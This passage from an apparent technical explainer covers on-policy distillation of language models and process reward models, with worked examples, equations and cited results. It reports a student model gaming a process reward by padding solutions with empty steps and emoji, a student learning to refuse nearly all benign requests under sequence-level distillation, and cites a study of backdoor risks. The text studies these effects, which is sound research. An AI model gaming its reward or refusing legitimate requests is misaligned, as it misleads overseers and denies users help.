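Thinking Machines illustrates the scores with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, solves the problem correctly. It penalised the tokens that began the phrases leading the student into the arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

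This happens because the teacher's probability for each token depends on the whole prefix, including the student's mistakes. Once the student has set up the ice cube problem as a sum, the result of that sum is the obvious continuation, so both models give it a high probability and the advantage is close to zero. The score measures whether the teacher would have continued the text in the same way, not whether the text is right.

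This mostly helps training, because the penalty falls where a different choice would have changed the outcome. If the student no longer starts the arithmetic, it won't reach the wrong answer.

The example also shows that the teacher can correct a student that has gone wrong only if the teacher itself would recover from that prefix, for instance by giving "wait" a high probability. Repetitive text can also score well, because repetition is easy to predict. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. That seems true, but behaviour that is probable under the teacher after a bad prefix may itself be bad. One chosen example also doesn't show how often the penalties fall in the right place.

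### Sampled token, top k and full vocabulary

The teacher's forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the loss above uses only one of them. For example, the student might have just three options at the start of the answer about 91, including "Let", which would begin "Let me check".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
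| Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| No | 0.38 | 0.55 | +0.37 |
| Let | 0.02 | 0.40 | +3.00 |

The exact reverse KL here is 1.29. A full-vocabulary loss computes it from all three rows. A sampled-token estimate uses only the row for the token the student samples, so it gives 2.48 most of the time, −0.37 often and −3.00 occasionally. Over many draws these values average 1.29, so the estimate is unbiased, as *OPRD* (2026) shows in general. But their standard deviation is about 1.5, which is larger than the KL itself. *KL for a KL* (2026) attributes unstable training to this high variance.

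The full-vocabulary loss removes the noise that comes from scoring only the sampled token at each position, although the prefixes the student reaches are still random. Its drawback is the amount of data it needs. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a 10,000-token rollout needs 1.5 billion teacher probabilities, or about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The student's update also has to pass gradients through the whole vocabulary at every position.

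As a compromise, top-k distillation compares the two models only on the student's $k$ likeliest tokens. With $k = 2$, the example keeps "Yes" and "No" and drops "Let". If the code rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the KL falls to 0.89 and "Let" gets no push, although the teacher gives it a probability of 0.40. This bias matters little when the student's top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability under both models, and most when the teacher gives high probability to a token that the student gives low probability.

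| | Sampled token | Student's top k | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the reverse KL at a position | None | Some, from omitted tokens | None |
| Noise from the draw of the token | High | Low | None |
| Teacher scores for 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 160,000 with k = 16 | 1.5 billion |
| Cost of the student's update | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one way to reduce the bias: it gathers all the omitted tokens into one bucket and compares the bucket's total probability under each model. In the example, this restores the exact 1.29 because the bucket holds only "Let". When the bucket holds thousands of tokens, the loss can reflect that the teacher gives them more total probability, but not which tokens should get it. The paper also found diminishing returns beyond a moderate $k$.

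Fu and colleagues take the top tokens from the teacher's distribution instead. This includes tokens to which the student gives too little probability, but it can leave out tokens the student wrongly favors. If only the teacher's top two tokens were used, they would be "No" and "Let", and the loss would not directly penalize "Yes", the token the student writes most often.

Top-k can also transfer far more data than the loss needs. An early version of Miles, the training framework described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, pooled the candidate tokens from every position in the rollout and had the teacher score the whole pool at each position. For 1,000 positions with 16 candidates each, that could mean 16 million scores when the loss needed only 16,000. The current version requests only each position's own candidates. LMSYS reports that sampling the student's rollouts is now the largest part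 of the work, with teacher scoring adding some overhead.

It isn't fully clear whether the richer signals train better students. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a car's path as text. Its average error was 0.373 metres with full-vocabulary feedback and 0.579 with sampled-token feedback, compared with 0.355 for the teacher. They present this as a comparison of learning algorithms with everything else equal, but the full-vocabulary student also used a different divergence, a blend of forward and reverse KL, and took half its training text from the correct answers. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

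On mathematics, the differences look smaller. Fu and colleagues started from a student that averaged 28.2 per cent on five benchmarks. Sampled-token distillation raised this to 36.4, and their teacher top-k version raised it to 41.7. But sampled-token distillation reached 40.7 once they excluded some problematic special tokens, so the choice of estimator accounts for perhaps one point of the difference. *REVO* (2026) found no benefit from top-k in its experiments.

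The choice of candidate tokens may matter more than their number. When Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, the teacher's top tokens gave an average of 41.7, and the student's top tokens plus the sampled one gave 41.9. When they alternated mathematics with household tasks in a text-based simulator, the teacher's tokens still gave 41.7 on mathematics, but the student's set gave 28.4, no real improvement on the untrained student. They treat this ranking as preliminary, which seems right. The sampled-token version remains the most widely adopted, according to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), and these results give little reason to avoid it for mathematics.

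### Sequence-level and token-level updates

All three estimators score a token using only the teacher's predictions at that position. But an early token also affects which prefixes come later, and the student's predictions may or may not match the teacher's after those prefixes. Minimising the reverse KL over whole rollouts would account for this.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, derive the difference. The reward for a whole rollout is the sum of its token scores, $\sum_j A_j$, and the gradient multiplies this sum by $\nabla \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$ at every position $t$. Scores from before position $t$ drop out on average, because the choice of $y_t$ can't affect them. What remains is

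$$\text{sequence-level update} = \sum_t \Big(\sum_{j \ge t} A_j\Big) \nabla \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

$$\text{token-level update} = \sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

A discount factor between 0 and 1 can interpolate between the two updates by reducing the weight on later scores. Thinking Machines sets it to zero, which gives the token-level update. In its post, the company says a higher value would be more mathematically correct but reports no improvement from using one.

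If "Yes, wait" were the whole rollout, the token-level update would give "Yes" an advantage of −2.48. The sequence-level update would add the later scores and give it +0.53, reinforcing a token that the teacher scored low because a token two places later scored well. Over many rollouts this error averages out, since later scores are zero or negative on average, but each sequence-level update is much noisier. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case variance grows with the fourth power of the rollout's length for the sequence-level update and with the square for the token-level one. For a thousand tokens, this difference in growth amounts to a factor of about a million, although the actual variance may be far below either bound.

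Besides noise, the sequence-level update has a problem that Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) call future agreement bias. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, they show that the update favours tokens after which student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher would almost never choose those tokens.

Strauss and colleagues' main example is a tree in which the student must choose "A" at each of 15 steps. The teacher chooses "A" with probability 0.9999 unless the first choice was "B", after which it chooses at random. Suppose the student initially chooses at random at every step. If it begins with "A", its probabilities will differ from the teacher's at all 14 later steps, with an average penalty of about 3.9 per step, so the first choice has a total score of about −54. If it begins with "B", the total score is about −8.5, all from that first choice, because both models choose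 at random afterwards. The sequence-level update therefore pushes the student towards "B", the wrong answer. Strauss and colleagues prove that for an idealised student, recovery takes time exponential in the square of the tree's depth, while the token-level update solves the task quickly. A small Transformer showed the same pattern, though it did eventually recover.

The bias also appears with real language models. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5 per cent of the benign requests. After sequence-level distillation, the student refused nearly all the benign requests, while token-level distillation moved its refusal rate towards the teacher's.

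Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave the student little room to diverge from the teacher. Suppose a teacher refuses a request 17.5 per cent of the time, always in the same words. A student that always refuses in those words has a reverse KL of only 1.74 for the whole rollout, compared with about 25 for a student that writes a helpful 500-token answer with an average reverse KL of 0.05 per token.

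For general use, the token-level update looks like the safer default, although some evidence favors the sequence-level update. In the distillation from 70 billion to 8 billion parameters, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found that correct sequence-level methods lowered the KL faster than token-level ones, especially with variance reduction. But it measured the KL over whole sequences, which a student can lower by refusing everything. Strauss and colleagues also describe cases where the bias helps. If a problem has several solutions and the student already follows the teacher closely on one of them, the sequence-level update can find that solution sooner.

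### Conditions for use

The subtraction makes sense only if both models divide text into the same tokens. Fu and colleagues give the example of the word "think" in angle brackets, which marks the start of a reasoning passage. The student writes the opening bracket as its own token, while the teacher would use a token that joins the bracket to "th". The teacher therefore gives the lone bracket a very low probability, and the student receives a large penalty for writing the same text the teacher would have written.

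Models from the same family can have this problem too. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a fine-tuned version of the student, and excluding special tokens still raised the average score from 36.4 to 40.7. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because most of it came from one 30-question competition, where the score rose from 10.0 to 26.7 per cent, or five more correct answers.

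The student must also give the teacher's preferred tokens some probability to begin with, or it will almost never sample them. Using the full vocabulary doesn't fully solve this, because reverse KL still weights each token by the student's probability. The pushes on the logits in the example at the start of the answer show the effect:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
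|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.72 | −0.55 |
| No | 0.38 | 0.55 | +0.63 | +0.17 |
| Let | 0.02 | 0.40 | +0.09 | +0.38 |

Both losses push the probability of "Yes" down. Reverse KL moves most of the probability to "No", which was already likely under the student, while forward KL pushes hardest on "Let", the token whose student probability is furthest below the teacher's.

Strauss and colleagues tested whether this matters on 480 short Python programs, each of which called for a library function released after the student. The teacher could use these functions. Distillation with forward KL, or with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, soon brought the student to the teacher's success rate. Reverse KL was much slower, even though it used the full vocabulary. They also prove that reverse KL takes longer to raise the probability of a very unlikely token, but this is weaker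 evidence than the experiment because the proven gap becomes slight for large vocabularies. With 150,000 tokens, the lower bound on the time reverse KL needs grows only as about the thirteenth root of one over the token's starting probability.

The usual remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its mathematics student on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model before distilling on-policy. To build an assistant with knowledge of its internal documents, the company first trained the model on them, because the base model had no information about their contents.

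A student that is already fairly competent may not need forward KL. Strauss and colleagues also trained students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, which the students could already solve 13 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Reverse KL did at least as well as forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew as the teachers got larger. This is probably because forward KL pushes a small student to imitate reasoning it can't carry out reliably, while reverse KL favours good approaches that the student can carry out.

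Finally, the update must leave out text the student didn't write, such as search results or error messages from tools. The teacher should still process this text, because it affects what should come next, but its tokens need an advantage of zero. Otherwise, a surprising search result would get a large negative score, and the update would train the student not to write text returned by the search engine. The derivation of the gradient also assumes that the student sampled every token it covers. Such errors can be easy to miss. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins supervised fine-tuning.

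### How the method developed

On-policy distillation descends from DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2010. Two papers adapted it to language models in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues minimised a divergence at each token of the student's own text and allowed different choices of divergence. Gu and colleagues used policy gradients to minimise the reverse KL over whole rollouts. They had to deal with repetitive and too-short outputs, which Strauss and colleagues now attribute partly to the future agreement bias.

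In 2025 the Qwen team used on-policy distillation to train smaller Qwen3 models and reported better mathematics scores than with reinforcement learning, using a fraction of the compute. Thinking Machines set out to replicate that result, and its October 2025 post presented the method in the simple form above, which samples one token per position and gives it no credit for its effect on later tokens. Fu and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have since reported using on-policy distillation or a similar method.

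## Where the teacher comes from

If the teacher gave every token the same probability as the student did, every score would be zero. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the signal becomes uninformative when teacher and student are too similar, so a small difference may not help much either. The teacher therefore needs some information or ability that the student lacks, but it needn't be a bigger model.

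### A larger model of the same family

A larger model from the same family usually divides text into the same tokens as the student. Its scores reflect its greater ability, because it gives higher probabilities to the continuations a more capable model would choose. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher that averaged 59.7 per cent on four mathematics competitions. On-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 15.4 to 42.6 per cent and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 8.8 to 23.1 per cent, both still far below the teacher. Fine-tuning on text raised them only to 35.1 and 13.5 per cent.

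A good teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. Thinking Machines presents its main mathematics experiment as distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion one, but it used the post-trained Qwen3-8B as the teacher because that worked slightly better. The student was the base version of the same model, so the teacher's whole advantage came from post-training.

### An earlier checkpoint

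Training a model on new material often damages behaviour it learned before. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before the damage still has that behaviour and can serve as a teacher to restore it. Thinking Machines tried this with its in-house assistant, a Qwen3-8B model trained on internal documents. The company measured how well the model recalled the documents and how well it followed instructions on IF-eval, a standard test.

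| Stage | Knowledge of the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of the original model's own answers, but no mixture of chat and documents kept instruction following at 85 per cent. Training a low-rank adapter instead of the full model didn't prevent the loss either. During distillation, the student answered general chat prompts and the original Qwen3-8B scored each token. If the student no longer followed a requested format, for example, the original would give its tokens a low probability.

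The choice of prompts probably matters a great deal, because the original model had never seen the documents and might well have penalised correct answers about them. Thinking Machines attributes the rise in the knowledge score from 36 to 41 per cent to positive transfer from chat ability. This was one run on a private test, so it is safer to conclude only that the distillation did not harm knowledge.

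Fine-tuning a model on its own answers doesn't preserve its behaviour in the same way. When Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-32B, instruction following got worse. Thinking Machines suggests that any finite batch differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model slightly and the remaining text is then off-policy. A fixed teacher that scores fresh rollouts keeps moving the student back towards the teacher's behaviour.

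Larger developers also use earlier checkpoints as teachers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's training ends with a distillation pass that recovers abilities lost during successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Several specialists

Developers train separate specialists and merge them because reinforcement learning in one domain tends to erode skills from another. Each prompt's teacher is the specialist in its domain, and the scoring is otherwise unchanged. Several model reports describe this method. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) merges five experts, in areas such as software engineering, terminal use and general knowledge. *Motif 3* (2026) merges seven, using only the teacher's log-probability for each sampled token and no outcome reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) merges twelve, including specialists in safety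 and in declining to answer, and uses the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary. Its twelve 250-billion-parameter teachers don't fit on the accelerators together, so the software keeps them in ordinary memory and loads each one when a prompt falls in its domain.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also includes DeepSeek-V4, which uses more than ten teachers, and MiMo-V2-Flash, which can combine the specialists' scores with outcome rewards. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that have no specialist.

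The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model, as Hugging Face points out. They therefore share the student's architecture and vocabulary, which makes token scores easy to compute. It also means that the specialists' weights can be averaged instead, which takes less compute than distillation, but the KAT-Coder report argues that averaging often improves one domain while making another worse.

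Yang and colleagues' results support this only in part. They trained a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The specialists scored 46.0 and 61.2 per cent in their own domains, and a student distilled from both scored 46.4 and 60.6. Averaging the specialists' weights and then moving the result further from the base model gave 45.0 and 62.6, without any further training. With only two specialists, averaging seems to be a serious alternative to distillation.

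Averaging and distillation also work together. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) averages its specialists to create the starting student, then distils from each of them. *Branch and Consolidate* does the same, because averaging increases the overlap between the student's preferred tokens and the teachers'.

### The same model with extra information

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with something more to read, such as a hint, an error message or a reference answer. If $h$ is the extra text, the score is

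$$A_t = \log S(y_t \mid h, c_t) - \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

A positive score means that the extra text made the student's token more likely.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher a full worked solution and freeze its parameters at their initial values. On competition mathematics, the method matched or beat GRPO using one 1,024-token rollout per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dense feedback, because the teacher was given whole solutions while GRPO's reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The teacher's and student's predictions differed more on words such as "wait" and "therefore" than on mathematical tokens, so the researchers had to cap each token's contribution to keep training stable. They note that the teacher can't help with problems whose solutions it doesn't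 understand.

Feedback from running the student's code can replace the written solution. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the teacher error messages and failed tests, along with a successful attempt by the student if there is one. With Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems, this method scored 48.8 per cent, against 41.2 for GRPO. The student trained on the same problems with half of the tests, so the result is better evidence of faster learning on those problems than of general programming skill.

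Hübotter and colleagues also measured how much the extra text helped before any training. The model solved 27.9 per cent of the problems alone, 32.5 per cent with error messages in its context, and 42.5 per cent with a successful attempt as well. They then averaged the token scores into a single number per rollout, which removes the dense signal but keeps the information. This version beat GRPO but did worse than the dense one, so both the information and the density contributed. The method needs a model that can use feedback, and on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

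Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, uses hints to train its model Composer 2.5. According to Hugging Face, the developers insert a hint about the desired behaviour, and the model with the hint teaches the model without it. Hugging Face reports that the model then behaves as intended without the hint, but gives no figure for how reliably. Hints and reference answers can also leak into what the student writes, which a later section discusses.

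### What reinforcement learning changed in a smaller model

A small model that has improved through reinforcement learning may still be worse than a large one. If the large model copies it, the large model can lose ability. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, transfer only what reinforcement learning changed. Their method, Direct-OPD, scores the student's token by comparing the small model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it:

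$$r_t = \log T_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log T_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Suppose a strong student gives "wait" a probability of 0.50 at some position, and reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability from 0.10 to 0.20. Ordinary distillation scores the token $\log(0.20/0.50) = -0.92$ and makes "wait" less likely, whereas Direct-OPD scores it $\log(0.20/0.10) = +0.69$ and makes it more likely.

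The theory behind this comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, then for a whole rollout $y$ with reward $r(y)$,

$$\log \frac{T_{\text{after}}(y)}{T_{\text{before}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The two checkpoints together therefore encode the reward. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and a follow-up paper, *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), doesn't assume that it gets to the optimum. The score also doesn't shrink as the student learns, because the student's own probability isn't in it. Feng and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point, which stops the student from chasing the score indefinitely.

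In the main test, the small teacher scored 51.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7. Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score to about 50, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change also gave better accuracy than training the large model directly. A 1,500-step run took about 160 hours on the small model and 320 on the large one, using 32 GPUs in each case, and the transfer added 4 hours on 8 GPUs.

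In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the transfer with two pairs of small checkpoints. They used older competitions to select the students' checkpoints and tested them on 93 problems from newer ones.

| Student | Starting accuracy | Gain from first pair | Gain from second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | +5.1 | +5.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6% | +4.9 | +2.0 |
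| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4% | +1.1 | +0.0 |

The gains were smallest for the best student, which is discouraging for a method meant to improve strong models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also identify a flaw in the score, which measures only relative change. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.40, even though the first hardly alters what the small model writes. Most of the results improved when they dropped the positions where the small model had changed least, but the strongest student still gained less than two points.

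### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation stops changing the student once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, because every score is then zero. The student can still do better than any one of its specialist teachers across all domains together, and an imperfect copy may slightly outperform its teacher on a particular test. But the objective does not train the student to go beyond its teachers' behavior.

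Yang and colleagues try to go further with reward extrapolation. They choose a reference model $R$, normally the student before distillation, and maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\log\frac{T(y)}{R(y)}\right] - \text{KL}(S \,\|\, R)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reference cancels out and this is ordinary distillation. For other values, the best possible student satisfies

$$\log S(y) = \log T(y) + (\lambda - 1)\big[\log T(y) - \log R(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

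The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student moves from the reference to the teacher and then continues in the same direction. For example, suppose the only choice is between "wait" and one other token, and the reference gives "wait" 0.10 while the teacher gives it 0.40. The student's target probability for "wait" is then 0.51 at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 0.62 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

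Yang and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter specialists described above. With $\lambda = 1.25$, a student of the mathematics specialist averaged 48.0 per cent, compared with 46.0 for the specialist and 46.5 after ordinary distillation. On code, the corresponding scores were 62.1, 61.2 and 60.8 respectively. The gains are small, and raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 could make training unstable and the results worse. Extrapolation amplifies every difference between teacher and reference, including those that don't help. The students' answers also got longer.

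With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6 to 45.3 per cent, still far below the teacher's 59.7. The student outperformed its teacher only when the teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained further.

Those teachers may have been undertrained. Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics specialist another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but its score rose only to 46.9. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) found more support for this explanation in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*. Their teacher scored 61.0 per cent on one competition. Ordinary matching brought the student to 61.2, while scoring tokens by the fixed difference between the teacher and the original student brought it to 65.1. But when they loosened a constraint on the teacher's training, the teacher reached 67.6 and the student no longer passed it. Some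 of a student's apparent gain over its teacher may therefore make up for constraints on the teacher's training.

### When there is no stronger model

A laboratory that already has the strongest model available has no larger teacher to copy, but it can still make a teacher from its own model. The new information must then come from other sources, such as graded answers, test results or written solutions. Hübotter and colleagues' student finished at 48.8 per cent with a teacher that had started at 42.5 per cent and whose parameters stayed frozen. The student could improve this much because the teacher kept receiving new feedback and new successful attempts as input.

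Chen and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence that a model can keep improving this way. In each round, they graded a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to a batch of problems, trained a teacher hard on those answers, and distilled the result into the model while keeping it close to its previous version. Over six rounds, the model's average on three competitions rose from 67.9 to 80.6 per cent. When they skipped the distillation and continued training the teacher on a second batch, the teacher's score rose only from 73.8 to 74.0.

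A damaged teacher that averaged only 36.4 per cent on five benchmarks still improved a student from 68.5 to 71.1, because the training score used the difference between two of the teacher's checkpoints.

Most of these results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on mathematics and code, where grading is easy. Laboratories training the largest models commonly merge specialists. They can use distillation to combine what the specialists learn and spread it to other models, but they still need reinforcement learning to train each specialist.

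## Process rewards: scoring each step of a solution

Reinforcement learning for a specialist usually grades only the final answer, which doesn't identify which steps deserve credit. A process reward model (PRM) addresses this without needing a stronger model to copy. It takes the problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. Conventions for dividing a solution into steps vary. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts a new step at every line break, while other systems use a special token or a fixed format.

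### What a step score can mean

A step score can record whether the step is correct. It can also estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which researchers call the value. Setlur and colleagues instead score the change in that chance, which they call progress. If $V_k$ is the estimated chance of success after step $k$, and $V_0$ is the chance before the first step, then

$$\text{progress}_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$$

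Suppose a student with a pass rate of 0.5 on (4 + 3) × 6 − 5 writes these four steps.

| Step | What the student wrote | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need (4 + 3) × 6 − 5. | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 = 7. | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 = 48. | No | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 48 − 5 = 43. | Depends on the rule | 0.1 | 0 |

The value after step 3 is 0.1 rather than 0 because the student sometimes checks its work and corrects the error.

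Progress is negative only at step 3, where the error is. The value is just as low at step 4, although the subtraction there is correct, and the restatement in step 1 has a value of 0.5, although it adds nothing to the solution. Correctness labels also locate the error if the labeller notices it, but the labeller needs a rule for step 4, which is valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

Scoring a step by its correctness can give a different result from scoring it by the progress it makes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, point out that a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end. Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that step scores should serve only to make the final answer right, because a student may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find it. That seems reasonable if only the answer matters. If a developer also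 wants the reasoning to be sound, progress is the wrong measure, since a lucky guess raises the chance of success as much as a valid deduction.

### Where the scores come from

The most direct source of step labels is human judgement. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained PRMs on people's labels for the steps of mathematics solutions. Lightman and colleagues released their labels as a public dataset, PRM800K. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM and tested how well the model found the first error in a solution. It scored 57.5 out of 100, narrowly beating the previous best on that benchmark, but still missed or misplaced many errors. Human labels are also too expensive to collect again each time the student changes.

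Math-Shepherd (2023) scores steps by repeated sampling instead of using people. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and estimates the step's value as the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If four out of eight do, the value is 0.5. Cui and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times more rollouts for each step than sampling whole answers alone.

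These estimates are noisy. With eight completions, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so the score of a harmless step is typically off by about 0.25, more than half the real drop in the example. A PRM trained on many labels can average out much of this noise. Setlur and colleagues found that it was better to label more prefixes when the sampling budget was small, and to run more completions from each prefix when the budget was larger.

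The model that finishes the solutions introduces another kind of error, which more completions can't remove. A strong model may correct a false step such as 7 × 6 = 48 and still reach the right answer, which gives the step a high value, while a weak model may fail after a good step and give it a low one.

Developers can also ask a language model to judge each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes variants in which one model both writes and evaluates its reasoning, and a further variant that combines several judging prompts with a check that works backwards. This avoids human labelling, but the scores depend on the judge model's biases.

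Some PRMs need no step labels at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model $\phi$ to predict whether a whole answer $y$ passes, but forces the prediction into a particular form:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\phi(y)}{\text{ref}(y)}$$

Here $\text{ref}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises $r(y)$ for answers that pass and lowers it for those that fail. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, $r(y)$ splits into one score per token:

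$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\phi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\text{ref}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

The paper calls this an implicit PRM. The formula closely resembles the score in Direct-OPD, which compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning. Adding step labels to the training data did not make the PRM better at choosing among answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with many turns. The method learns from pairs of attempts, one better than the other, and scores each action instead of each token.

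A simple rule can score steps exactly in a few tasks, but most reasoning in ordinary language has no such rule. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer Transformer to find paths through a graph. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next move. These estimates were biased when only complete valid paths earned a reward. Adding a penalty for every move between unconnected points removed the bias.

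### How step scores enter PPO and GRPO

The usual approach puts each step's score on the step's last token and gives every other token a score of zero. A token's advantage is then the sum of all the scores from that point on, minus a baseline:

$$A_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} r_s - b_t$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 1, every token in a step gets the same total before the baseline.

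PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm than GRPO, gets its baseline from a critic, which predicts the total still to come. PPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. GRPO uses the group average instead, and Cheng and colleagues' version does this separately for the outcome reward and the step scores:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \frac{G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

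$R_i$ is the outcome reward of rollout $i$, and $G_{i,t}$ is the sum of its step scores from position $t$ on. Cui and colleagues also keep the two separate because mixing the raw values can make training numerically unstable.

The choice between these algorithms seems to make little difference. Cheng and colleagues tried four ways of computing the advantage and found similar performance over the first 150 steps of training. The version with a critic was slightly steadier near the end, but its forward and backward passes took about 30 per cent longer. The way the step scores are combined makes a much larger difference.

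### Choosing answers and training on scores

For their well-known result, Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem, scored the steps of each solution with the PRM, and took the highest-scoring solution as the final answer. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, as reinforcement learning would.

Cheng and colleagues' PRM was also good at choosing among sampled answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 42.4 per cent of the competition problems in MATH with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4 per cent, and using the PRM to choose the answer raised it to 62.6 per cent.

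Training requires a more reliable PRM than choosing among existing answers does, because the student changes in response to the scores. When a PRM only chooses, its errors matter only if one of the answers happens to trigger them. In reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring steps more common, including steps that scored high by mistake.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH with PPO, using a PRM with labels made in the style of Math-Shepherd. Adding the PRM's step scores to the outcome reward gave lower accuracy than the outcome reward alone, and solutions became longer, with many more steps.

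In one case, the student had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first steps were phrases like "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but each scored above 0.9. Later steps were only a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. There were so many steps that the total reached 146.42, although a correct final answer is worth only 1.

The PRM that had chosen answers well for Cheng and colleagues also failed in training when they summed its scores. The student collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 it averaged around 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 per cent for the untrained model.

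### Why summing rewards padding

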